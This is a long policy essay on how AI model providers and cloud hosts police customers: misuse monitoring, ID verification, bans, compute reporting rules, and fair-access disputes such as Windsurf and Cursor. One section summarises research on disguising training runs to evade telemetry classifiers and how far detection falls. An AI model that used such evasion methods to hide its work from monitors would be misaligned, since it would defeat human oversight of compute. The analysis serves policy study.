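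Under the programme described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to keep the stored text in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will analyse a rolling window of that text for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen customer credentials. Any flags will go to the customer's own staff to investigate, and no Anthropic employee will have to read the text. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

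This suits a bank that worries about hackers or a dishonest employee, because the bank wants to catch them as much as Anthropic does. It would work badly if the customer's managers were responsible for the misuse, since they would receive the flags. Anthropic developed the programme with more than 100 companies, including large banks in closely regulated industries, where that risk is probably low.

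Until the programme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with nothing stored. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to these customers and that Anthropic may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. These customers have the strongest privacy protection, but their traffic is also the hardest to search for patterns that take days to emerge.

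### Identity verification

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity. The checks applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The user photographs a government-issued ID and may have to take a live selfie, which software compares with the picture on the ID. Persona, the contractor that runs the checks, also supplies age verification for ChatGPT.

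Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* gives only broad triggers for identity checks. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or because of other safety and compliance measures. ypyl gives more specific triggers, saying that Anthropic asks for ID when it suspects abuse or use by a minor.

The privacy terms that took effect on 8 July cover verification for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* notes that they do not apply to the Team and Enterprise plans or to the developer platform. But by August the help page had added business verification, in which an organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows a photo ID.

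For identity checks, Anthropic accepts only original physical documents such as passports, driving licences and national identity cards. It does not accept digital licences, student cards or photocopies, so some honest users will struggle to pass. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on them and shares them with others only when a valid legal process requires it.

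Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, because a banned user can get a new email address in minutes but few people can get a second genuine passport in another name. The checks can also lead to bans directly. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of the help page, lists reasons Anthropic might ban someone after verification, including creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. An ID can reveal a user's age and suggest where they live. The August page mentions only repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service, which gives a banned user less information about the possible reason.

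### More access for verified users

Verification can also give people more access. A security professional who tests a company's defences with its permission does much the same work as a criminal hacker. Anthropic's policy allows the professional's work, but the classifier can't detect the permission and may block the work. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. It also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for biological work, and each program has its own eligibility criteria.

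Anthropic also varies access by releasing one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can pay to use it. Only approved partners can use Mythos, which may therefore answer requests that Fable refuses.

Anthropic may make exceptions to its usage rules to fit a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

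Graded access lets a provider set strict filters for the public without refusing everyone who has a legitimate need, but researchers without an institution behind them may find it harder to qualify. An account with relaxed safeguards is also more valuable to a thief, and verifying its owner does not prove who is using it. Providers therefore need to keep watching these accounts especially for unusual behaviour after granting access.

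### How far a ban reaches

A ban can apply to a single key, an end user (through OpenAI's safety identifier, for example), a whole organisation or a person. On Bedrock, AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to the entire service, including when the customer fails to answer its questions about a possible violation. AWS sends those questions to the email address on the account, so a company that doesn't check that address could lose access.

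Anthropic's bans apply to the person, not just the account. It forbids the usual ways of getting around a ban, which are opening a new account, borrowing someone else's and going through an unauthorised reseller. It also forbids customers to give access to anyone it has banned. On a literal reading, a firm breaks this rule if it hires a banned person and gives them a Claude account, even though it has no obvious way to find out about the ban.

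The consequences are most serious when a provider suspends a whole organisation. Tom's Hardware reported that the Argentine startup Belo lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once and regained it after about 15 hours. During such a suspension, employees can't open chats and projects stored in the app, so they can continue only with work they have saved elsewhere.

Providers may keep billing a customer after suspending its access. In one reported suspension of a company on Claude's Team plan, all users, including administrators, were locked out, but the company's API keys kept working and it still received a renewal bill. Anthropic had not confirmed the report. If it is accurate, the company's software could have kept sending requests and incurring charges that no administrator could see.

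## The case for making providers enforcers of AI policy

Providers developed identity checks, monitoring and bans mainly to enforce their own rules. Some researchers and legislators want governments to use the same tools to enforce public policy on AI. They argue that providers can act quickly, already hold much of the evidence and are few enough for a government to supervise.

The simplest argument for provider enforcement is speed. A provider can refuse a customer's next request or shut down the customer's machines within minutes, long before a regulator could finish an investigation. It can also change its rules within weeks, as OpenAI did for intermediaries, while a legislature usually takes longer to amend a statute.

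Renting out computing power also preserves more control than selling chips. Heim and Egan pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment on American export controls, that once a government has allowed a chip to leave the country, it has no direct control over who gets it next. A cloud host, however, can restrict access by location and withdraw it later.

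Providers already collect much of the information needed to enforce AI policy as part of running their businesses, including cloud companies' billing records and the text that customers send to model developers. Few cloud companies can supply enough chips to train a leading model, and each typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator could reach many developers through a handful of companies.

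But no single company has all these advantages. A cloud host has few customers large enough to train a leading model, but it normally can't see what they compute. A model developer can see what its customers are doing, but it may have millions of them.

### Four roles for cloud hosts

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, the most detailed version of the proposal, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud hosts should help governments oversee AI as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, and so do banks when they act against money laundering.

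The scheme covers only customers that use enough computing power to develop or run the most advanced models. A company that trains models in its own data centres would have to follow the same rules as one that rents computing power. Services that sell access to ready-made models, such as OpenAI's API, fall outside the scheme, though Heim and colleagues thought the four roles could help there too.

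As a securer, a host protects customers' models and data from theft. Hosts already guard their buildings, update the software built into their hardware and keep customers' systems apart. Heim and colleagues judged these measures adequate against opportunistic hackers but not state-backed ones. They suggested that governments could set stricter standards by law, as the United States does for data centres that hold health or defence data. Customers would still have to protect their own accounts and software.

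As a record keeper, a host stores information about who its customers are, what hardware they rent and how long they use it, but doesn't have to analyse it. Regulators could use combined figures from these records to follow trends in AI development, and after an accident they could trace the company that trained the model involved. Hosts would keep the more detailed records confidential unless an enforcement case required them.

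A host acting as a verifier has to check that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they have declared. It can estimate how much computing a customer uses from its billing data. If *N* chips, each capable of *p* operations a second, run for *t* seconds at a fraction *u* of their peak speed, they perform about *N* × *p* × *u* × *t* operations. The host can also look for signs of training. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six hosts and learned that companies often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

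Without seeing a customer's code or data, a cloud provider can't confirm what data the customer used for training or whether it ran a particular safety test. Some newer chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this method in commercial use.

As an enforcer, a host restricts service to customers who break the rules. It could withhold chips until a developer proves it has notified the government, slow a suspicious job, or close the account. Hosts can already close accounts easily, but they can't reliably block a particular model, because identifying it would again require access to the customer's code or data. A host worried about one model might therefore have to stop much of the customer's other work. Heim and colleagues suggested that any legal power to halt training or deployment could come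 with a process for appeal and correction.

### A customer who crosses the threshold

Suppose a company asks a host for 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about that many chips for that long to perform 10^26 operations, with the chips running at 34% of their peak speed. At the time, an American executive order required developers to report any training run larger than that. A request that large would be enough to put the company among the few customers who need close checks. The host would verify the company's identity, find out who ultimately owns it and ask what it plans to run.

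The company replies that it will train several smaller models, each well below the threshold. The host then counts the chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by Egan and Heim in which hosts set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without reading customers' data. The full booking is about 130 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come on day 45.

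The host can now compare the chips' activity with the company's declaration. If the company is training several small models, the chips should exchange data mostly within separate groups. If all 60,000 exchange data in one pattern, they are probably training one large model. The host asks for an explanation, as a bank might after a suspicious transfer. Unless the company can show that the host has misread the traffic or that the company has already notified the government, the host reports the company to the regulator and may slow or pause the job during the investigation.

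In 2024, however, no American law explicitly required a host to stop this training run. The rules then under discussion let the government restrict access only for foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that making providers enforcers would probably require new legislation.

### American rules and bills

The American plan to make cloud hosts check their customers began as a measure against foreign hackers. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to write the rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to AI by requiring hosts to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

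The US Department of Commerce published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 that would require cloud hosts and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presented the rule as a way to stop foreigners from using American services against American interests. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule*, a host that couldn't verify someone could refuse to open an account, offer a temporary restricted one, or close or monitor an existing one. A host could seek an exemption by setting up an approved programme to deter abuse. The government could also prohibit service to certain customers. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* discussed this power and the rule's resemblance to financial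 regulation.

The rule was much broader than the scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud*, because it covered foreign customers of any size. Heim and colleagues noted criticism that universal checks would harm privacy and make American hosts less competitive while doing little against cyber threats. They didn't defend such checks and discussed only the customers with enough computing power for frontier AI.

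In September 2024 Commerce proposed a second rule that would require AI developers and cloud providers to report on advanced models and large computing clusters. The reports would include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024).

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's order. The customer-verification rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed but not final. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), that would give Commerce 180 days to issue regulations requiring hosts to verify foreign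 customers. He would have had little reason to propose this if hosts already had that duty. His bill would also make Commerce bar certain foreign customers if it found them using American clouds for malicious cyber activity.

Congress has made more progress on export controls. Commerce doesn't currently treat cloud services as exports, so a Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let Commerce regulate such remote access through licences and penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two senators, one from each party, had introduced a companion bill in December. A brief from the policy institute IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The legislation was still before Congress on 30 July,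 when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

A third bill, the Cloud Security Act, would address a legal obstacle to sharing the records that providers keep. Rep. Josh Gottheimer introduced it with Rep. John Moolenaar in June 2026. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, current law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. The bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. In the same announcement, Moolenaar said that it would "require" hosts to verify users' identities, which would burden them much more than voluntary reporting. If Gottheimer's office is right about current law, a host that volunteered to report customers as Heim and colleagues propose could face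 legal action.

American hosts therefore still seem to have no general duty to verify their customers, almost six years after the first order. This slow progress supports the claim that providers can change rules faster than governments. It also leaves hosts to decide for themselves whom to check, without the public mandate Heim and colleagues wanted them to have.

### Hidden work and confidential data

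To act as verifiers, providers must recognise a workload from the outside, and customers may try to disguise it. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that was 95% accurate, but thought even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings such as power use, temperature and memory use, which reveal nothing about the content of a customer's data. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

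They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with ordinary model use or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The classifier usually still recognised the training when the disguise was new to it, but its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against disguises designed by someone who had studied its inner workings. The largest experiments used only eight chips, compared with 60,000 in the example above, although training spread across several chips was easier to detect than training on one. Disguises also waste computing power, which would be very expensive with 60,000 chips.

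A classifier of this kind can show that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model is dangerous. To find that out, a host would have to look at the customer's data. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) compares government requirements to do so to encryption backdoors, and objects that they could violate customers' First Amendment right to free speech and Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. Heim and colleagues also consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, but they argue that chip counts and traffic patterns are enough for the checks they propose, and that hosts could limit their reports to cases where they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

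That reply works less well for everyday model use, where the danger usually lies in what a customer asks the model to do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the argument for using providers as intermediaries to this stage, because developers can now make a finished model more capable by giving it more time to reason or turning it into an agent. Ansari identified 20 possible controls and rated each against 12 kinds of adversary. He found that providers already sell or use technology for 15 of the controls, including account identification, rate limits and off-switches. Those three were each adequate against only two kinds of adversary, and none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself.

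Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy more than counting chips does. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests a narrower approach, in which software keeps a customer's logs only when a highly precise detector finds signs of a particular misuse, such as developing a pathogen.

### Evasion and flight abroad

A customer could stay below a threshold by splitting a training run among several hosts, each of which sees only its own share. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation needs, a developer training the next one would need more than ten hosts to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply that much computing.

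This is a good reply for runs far above the threshold, but a run 50% above it could be split between two hosts. To catch these cases, Heim and colleagues want hosts to track both how fast customers use computing and how much they use in total, and to share information with one another. They admit that sharing could raise antitrust problems, and that governments would have to keep revising the threshold because better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous model needs.

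Independent checks are hardest to arrange when the developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to the host. The developer and host then both profit from faster AI development and may have reason to hide a violation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that monitoring through hosts requires their cooperation, and suggests that authorities inspect their facilities. Heim and colleagues also propose protecting whistleblowers and possibly licensing hosts.

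Customers could also move their work to a country without such rules. Heim and colleagues therefore want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries that refused to join could lose access to advanced chips. The threat would work only while the United States and its allies led in making those chips, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could damage the American chip industry. Some governments might keep their rules weak to attract investment, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to do.

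### The risk of refusing too many customers

Legal duties could make hosts too cautious, because a host that misses a violation may face a large fine, while one that wrongly refuses a small customer loses only that customer's business. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that hosts deny large amounts of computing to anyone they haven't verified. It cites a $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank for failures in its customer checks as evidence that governments can enforce such duties. Fines of that size would also give hosts good reason to turn away anyone whose documents were hard to check.

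Heim and colleagues guard against this mainly by keeping their scheme narrow. It would cover a small number of large companies, so hosts could investigate each one properly and try lesser measures before ending service. That seems convincing for a customer spending tens of millions of dollars, because the host would lose a lot by refusing its business and the customer could afford to contest the decision. It seems much less convincing for Commerce's proposed rule, which would have applied to every foreign customer, or for a model developer with millions of accounts.

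Smaller hosts might also struggle to pay for the checks, which would leave customers with fewer alternatives when a provider refuses them. Heim and colleagues suggest that public agencies could reduce the cost by setting common standards and supporting open-source verification tools.

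## Whether providers owe their customers fair access

A provider that can refuse customers for safety reasons can also refuse them for business reasons, and many companies now depend on a model they don't own. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, had built their business around AI. Nearly all of them relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

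Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, regard the leading models as essential infrastructure. They want the law to stop developers from discriminating unfairly between customers, as it stopped railways and telephone companies. Others argue that a developer may choose its customers, as most businesses do. The two sides disagree mainly about how easily a refused customer can switch to another model, and about whether outsiders can distinguish refusals made for safety from those made to protect the provider's business.

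### The AI Neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for fair access. It borrows from net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike, and from older law. English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century.

The draft statute covers anyone who offers a foundation model, a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and anyone who owns or controls such a company. It has no minimum size, so a start-up selling its first model would have the same duties as Google. On a literal reading, it also covers cloud hosts and routers that sell access to other companies' models. An earlier bill on large platforms, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, was more cautious and would have applied only to platforms that regulators had designated.

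The draft forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or the versions of a model they can use. A provider's own products and the companies it has invested in count as customers. Anthropic could not give its coding agent, Claude Code, faster service than a comparable rival, and OpenAI could not favour Harvey, a legal software company that its start-up fund has backed. Providers could still sell different tiers of service at different prices.

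Some practices would be illegal in themselves. A provider could not favour its affiliates when allocating scarce computing power, charge customers for switching models or using several at once, or use confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that customer. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on service quality and refusing service.

Providers would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on American sanctions, export-control or security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but their draft doesn't quite create them. It states that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". That frees providers from a duty to prevent misuse, but the aim was presumably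 to let them refuse service to the people responsible.

Better drafting could fix this. A harder problem is legal conduct that a provider considers dangerous, such as some biological research or the AI development work that Anthropic restricted in Fable 5. The provider would have to show that its refusal was reasonable, but the draft includes no test for reasonableness.

Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could try to issue one, but companies would certainly challenge it in court. Antitrust suits are slow and deal with one developer at a time. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open which agency would enforce the law and whether customers could sue.

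### Windsurf and other cut-offs

The proposal's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran by default on an Anthropic model that Windsurf had adapted. By April 2025 Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that they had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the start-up's access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Some frustrated users left for competitors.

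Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reports were the main reason and gave limited computing power as another. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The shortage may well have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf rather than another customer.

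Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that Anthropic also wanted to protect Claude Code, which it had launched in February and was selling to the same programmers. That is possible, but Anthropic kept serving Cursor, another coding tool that competed with Claude Code, which suggests that OpenAI's interest in buying Windsurf mattered more. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude.

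Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off. Anthropic could have replied that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to an independent one. The draft rule specifically mentions customers with ties to the provider, but not customers that belong to a competitor, so a court would have had to decide.

Anthropic has refused other competitors since. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself in August 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been using Claude as a customer of Cursor, one of Anthropic's own customers.

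OpenAI did something similar after SpaceX, another Musk company, bought Cursor for $60 billion. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before.

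Developers' terms allow such refusals. Of the 30 developers' policies Klyman compared, 16 prohibited customers from using the developer's models to build a competing service, six prohibited only training on a model's outputs, and eight had no explicit ban of either kind. Brookings found that the three leading developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all have a clause against competing with them. Anthropic's is the broadest because it covers any competing "product or service", while the other two concern competing models.

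That clause affects more customers each time Anthropic launches a product. Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026 and Claude Design in April. Many in the industry saw Claude Design as a challenge to Figma, a design software company and Anthropic partner. 卜's *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, a Chinese-language article drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Figma's chief executive publicly accused Anthropic of a lack of consistent candour. Several founders concluded that Anthropic might compete with them at any time and began looking seriously at cheaper open models. Anthropic hadn't cut Figma off, but the possibility was enough to damage trust.

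### A platform's neutrality without its duties

Supporters of fair access also object to the terms that ordinary users must accept. In early 2023 the terms of 13 generative AI services, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, were similar, although the companies differed in size, product and home country. Almost all gave users ownership of what the model produced, and all made users responsible if that output infringed someone's copyright. Providers commonly reserved the right to judge violations themselves, and Midjourney stated "We are not a democracy" in its terms.

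Social networks and web hosts have long justified similar terms by saying that they only pass on what other people write. This is a weak justification for an AI company, because its own model writes the answer. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also gives hosts duties in return for their protection from liability. They must publish clear moderation rules, apply them with due regard for users' fundamental rights and give reasons for their decisions.

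The Act defines a host as a service that stores content its users supply. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a model on its own, though it can cover a search engine with a model built in. As a result, AI providers escape most of a platform's duties even though they present themselves as neutral platforms. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's main law on fair competition between platforms, bans the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

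Klyman also complains that developers write usage policies without input from large customers or individuals. Large customers can negotiate exceptions, but individuals can't. He thinks the companies base their choices more on their own legal, political and reputational risks than on risks to users. As evidence, he notes that 26 of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited misinformation, while only 21 explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse material and other harm to children. But all 30 also banned illegal content in general, which covers the worst of that material, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

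Strict rules can also exclude people with good reasons to break them. Klyman gives the example of drug charities, whose advice on using drugs more safely may fall under a ban on content about illegal substances. None of seven leading developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against safety research.

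The neutrality draft would help these people very little, because a provider that refused every drug charity would be treating similar customers alike. To protect these people, the law would have to give customers a right to be told why they were refused service and to some form of appeal, but the draft requires only that providers publish their policies on refusing service.

### Measuring discrimination

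A provider can weaken a competitor without cutting it off, by making the service it provides to that competitor slightly slower or less reliable. The competitor may never find out why. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a way to detect this without access to users' data or the model's parameters.

An auditor would send similar requests through the provider's own product and through a competitor's account, from the same region, at similarly busy times and on the same tier of service, then compare how long the slowest requests took and how many failed. Suppose 95% of requests from the provider's coding tool finished within four seconds, while 95% of the competitor's finished within five, which is 25% longer. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap above about 15% that persists over a rolling seven-day window, unless the provider can point to a documented,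 objective reason. An innocent reason might be that the provider's product runs in the same building as the model.

They would apply their rules only to a provider that competes with its customers, can give them worse service, and sells a model that would be costly to replace. This avoids the burden that the Vanderbilt draft would place on small developers. They also want providers to record which outside tools their agents choose and to offer a fast way to resolve disputes.

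The audit is good at finding hidden slowdowns, but it would add little in a case like Windsurf's, where everyone knew that Anthropic had withdrawn access and the argument was about whether it had the right to do so.

### The case for choosing one's customers

Defenders of the provider's freedom start from ordinary commercial law, which doesn't normally require a company to supply its competitors. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), and Brookings concludes that even a monopolist's refusal to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal. Kaplan's remark about selling Claude to OpenAI rests on the same idea. A provider may also object to what a customer stands for or intends to do, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

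Barnett (2026) calls antitrust intervention in this market "precrime antitrust", meaning it would punish companies for harm they haven't yet done. Windsurf is at least one actual case, but one case is little basis for regulating every developer in the country.

Liability for harm is another argument against a duty to serve. More than 40 of the 127 kinds of use that Klyman found in developers' policies involve potentially illegal content, and he thinks developers prohibit them partly to reduce their legal risk. Telephone companies must serve almost everyone, but the law generally doesn't hold them responsible for what callers say. The Vanderbilt draft would give AI developers a similar duty without that protection. A developer could then be sued for refusing a customer or, if it agreed to serve them, for what they did with the model.

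Providers also need to keep some detection methods secret. OpenAI's investigators found Chinese operators who had studied how Facebook detects coordinated accounts and planned to keep backup accounts in case they lost some. That is a good reason to withhold details from people suspected of deception, but Anthropic had no detection method to protect when it cut off Windsurf.

Computing power is also scarce, and when a provider has too little, some customers have to go without. A neutral provider could still ration it, for example by closing a plan to all new subscribers, as OpenAI did with its $200 subscription. The Vanderbilt draft would prevent providers from giving affiliates priority. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that a large cloud company had moved a start-up down the queue for advanced chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

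Finally, customers can switch providers. Brookings supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination, but argues that refusing to serve a competitor achieves little while several developers sell equally capable models. Cursor's experience supports this. The State of AI (2026) reports that within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would add computing power for Claude inside Cursor.

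### What the courts gave cut-off customers

The best-known lawsuit by a cut-off customer involved web hosting. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud, AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services the next night because Parler had no effective way to deal with posts encouraging violence. Parler sued for breach of contract, antitrust violations and interference with its business, and asked the court to restore its service while the case proceeded.

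Parler relied on a clause that gave a party in breach of the contract 30 days to fix the breach. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) shows that this clause gave Parler little protection, because the next provision let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend Parler. AWS could suspend Parler as soon as it determined that Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke AWS's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

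The antitrust claim was no stronger. Parler alleged that AWS had acted to help Twitter, but it offered no evidence of an agreement between them, and AWS did not even host Twitter's main service. Parler didn't bring a free speech claim under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. Judge Barbara Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business could be irreparable harm, but Parler weakened its case by admitting that money could compensate for much of the damage. She rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content.

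Rothstein's ruling was preliminary and left Parler's claims undecided. A customer who denied breaking the rules would have a better case, especially if the provider had acted on a mistaken suspicion. Parler dropped the federal suit on 2 March and filed a new one in state court, alleging that AWS knew its accusations against Parler were false, TechCentral reported. The case then moved to federal court and back, according to The Chronicle.

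Parler had found a new host long before that, returning in mid-February after at least six large providers had reportedly turned it down, according to Competition Policy International's *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*. It had at best a minimal website for about a month, and even a later court victory could not have brought back the users it lost in that time.

OpenAI's services agreement has much the same structure, and because it sends disputes to arbitration, fewer of them will produce public rulings.

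No court appears to have ordered an AI provider to restore a customer's account. The nearest ruling came in a lawsuit that a woman filed against OpenAI in April 2026. She said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

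Freiberger reports in *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* that OpenAI had earlier suspended the same man over something related to weapons and then restored his account. Freiberger criticised the judge for not considering the man's First Amendment rights, which matter more here than in Parler's case because a court, part of the government, ordered the exclusion. Other providers will probably conclude from the case that restoring a suspended account can lead to a lawsuit. Someone who loses an account by mistake, however, will rarely find it worth suing.

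### When a provider judges its own critics

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose posts concerned its interests. One group had written posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI needs many more data centres, so it was removing critics of an industry it depends on. It said it banned the accounts because they belonged to covert influence operations that probably originated in China, not because of the opinions they expressed.

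OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains fairly strong evidence for this in the data-centre case. The users wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for comments written as if by Americans of various backgrounds. They also asked for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, which ChatGPT refused to write, and uploaded work reports about building credible social media accounts and avoiding detection. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

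Hiding who is behind a political campaign is deceptive even if its claims are true. OpenAI also doesn't allow access from China, so it could have banned these users for their location alone. The Vanderbilt proposal would not have prevented a ban, because it allows providers to act against deception.

The second group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to a network of accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. This link is weaker because none of the posts about stolen data appeared to come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI inferred the connection largely from how the accounts reposted one another and quoted the same post within hours. OpenAI also could not establish which institution the operators worked for. But it did not need the link to the X network to justify the bans, since the users had described their own accounts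 as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood social media.

OpenAI found that neither campaign had reached many people, and it acknowledged that the debate about data centres and electricity prices was legitimate. The accounts had linked to genuine news stories. Publishing the case could still help OpenAI by making local opponents of data centres look like dupes of a foreign government. Publication also benefited the public, because people can't judge a covert campaign unless someone discloses it.

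Outsiders can't check the prompts or account records, and they don't know whether OpenAI searches as hard for covert campaigns that support data centres as for those that oppose them. If it did, and required similar evidence to ban accounts on either side of the debate, the suspicion of bias would largely disappear. An independent auditor could test this by examining a sample of closed cases from both sides, without revealing how OpenAI found them.

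### Where the two sides part

Shifts in market share give some support to the view that customers can switch providers. According to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later, while Anthropic's rose to 40%. But the market was growing fast, so much of the change could have come from new customers choosing Anthropic rather than existing ones leaving OpenAI. By the same figures, three companies held almost 90% of the market.

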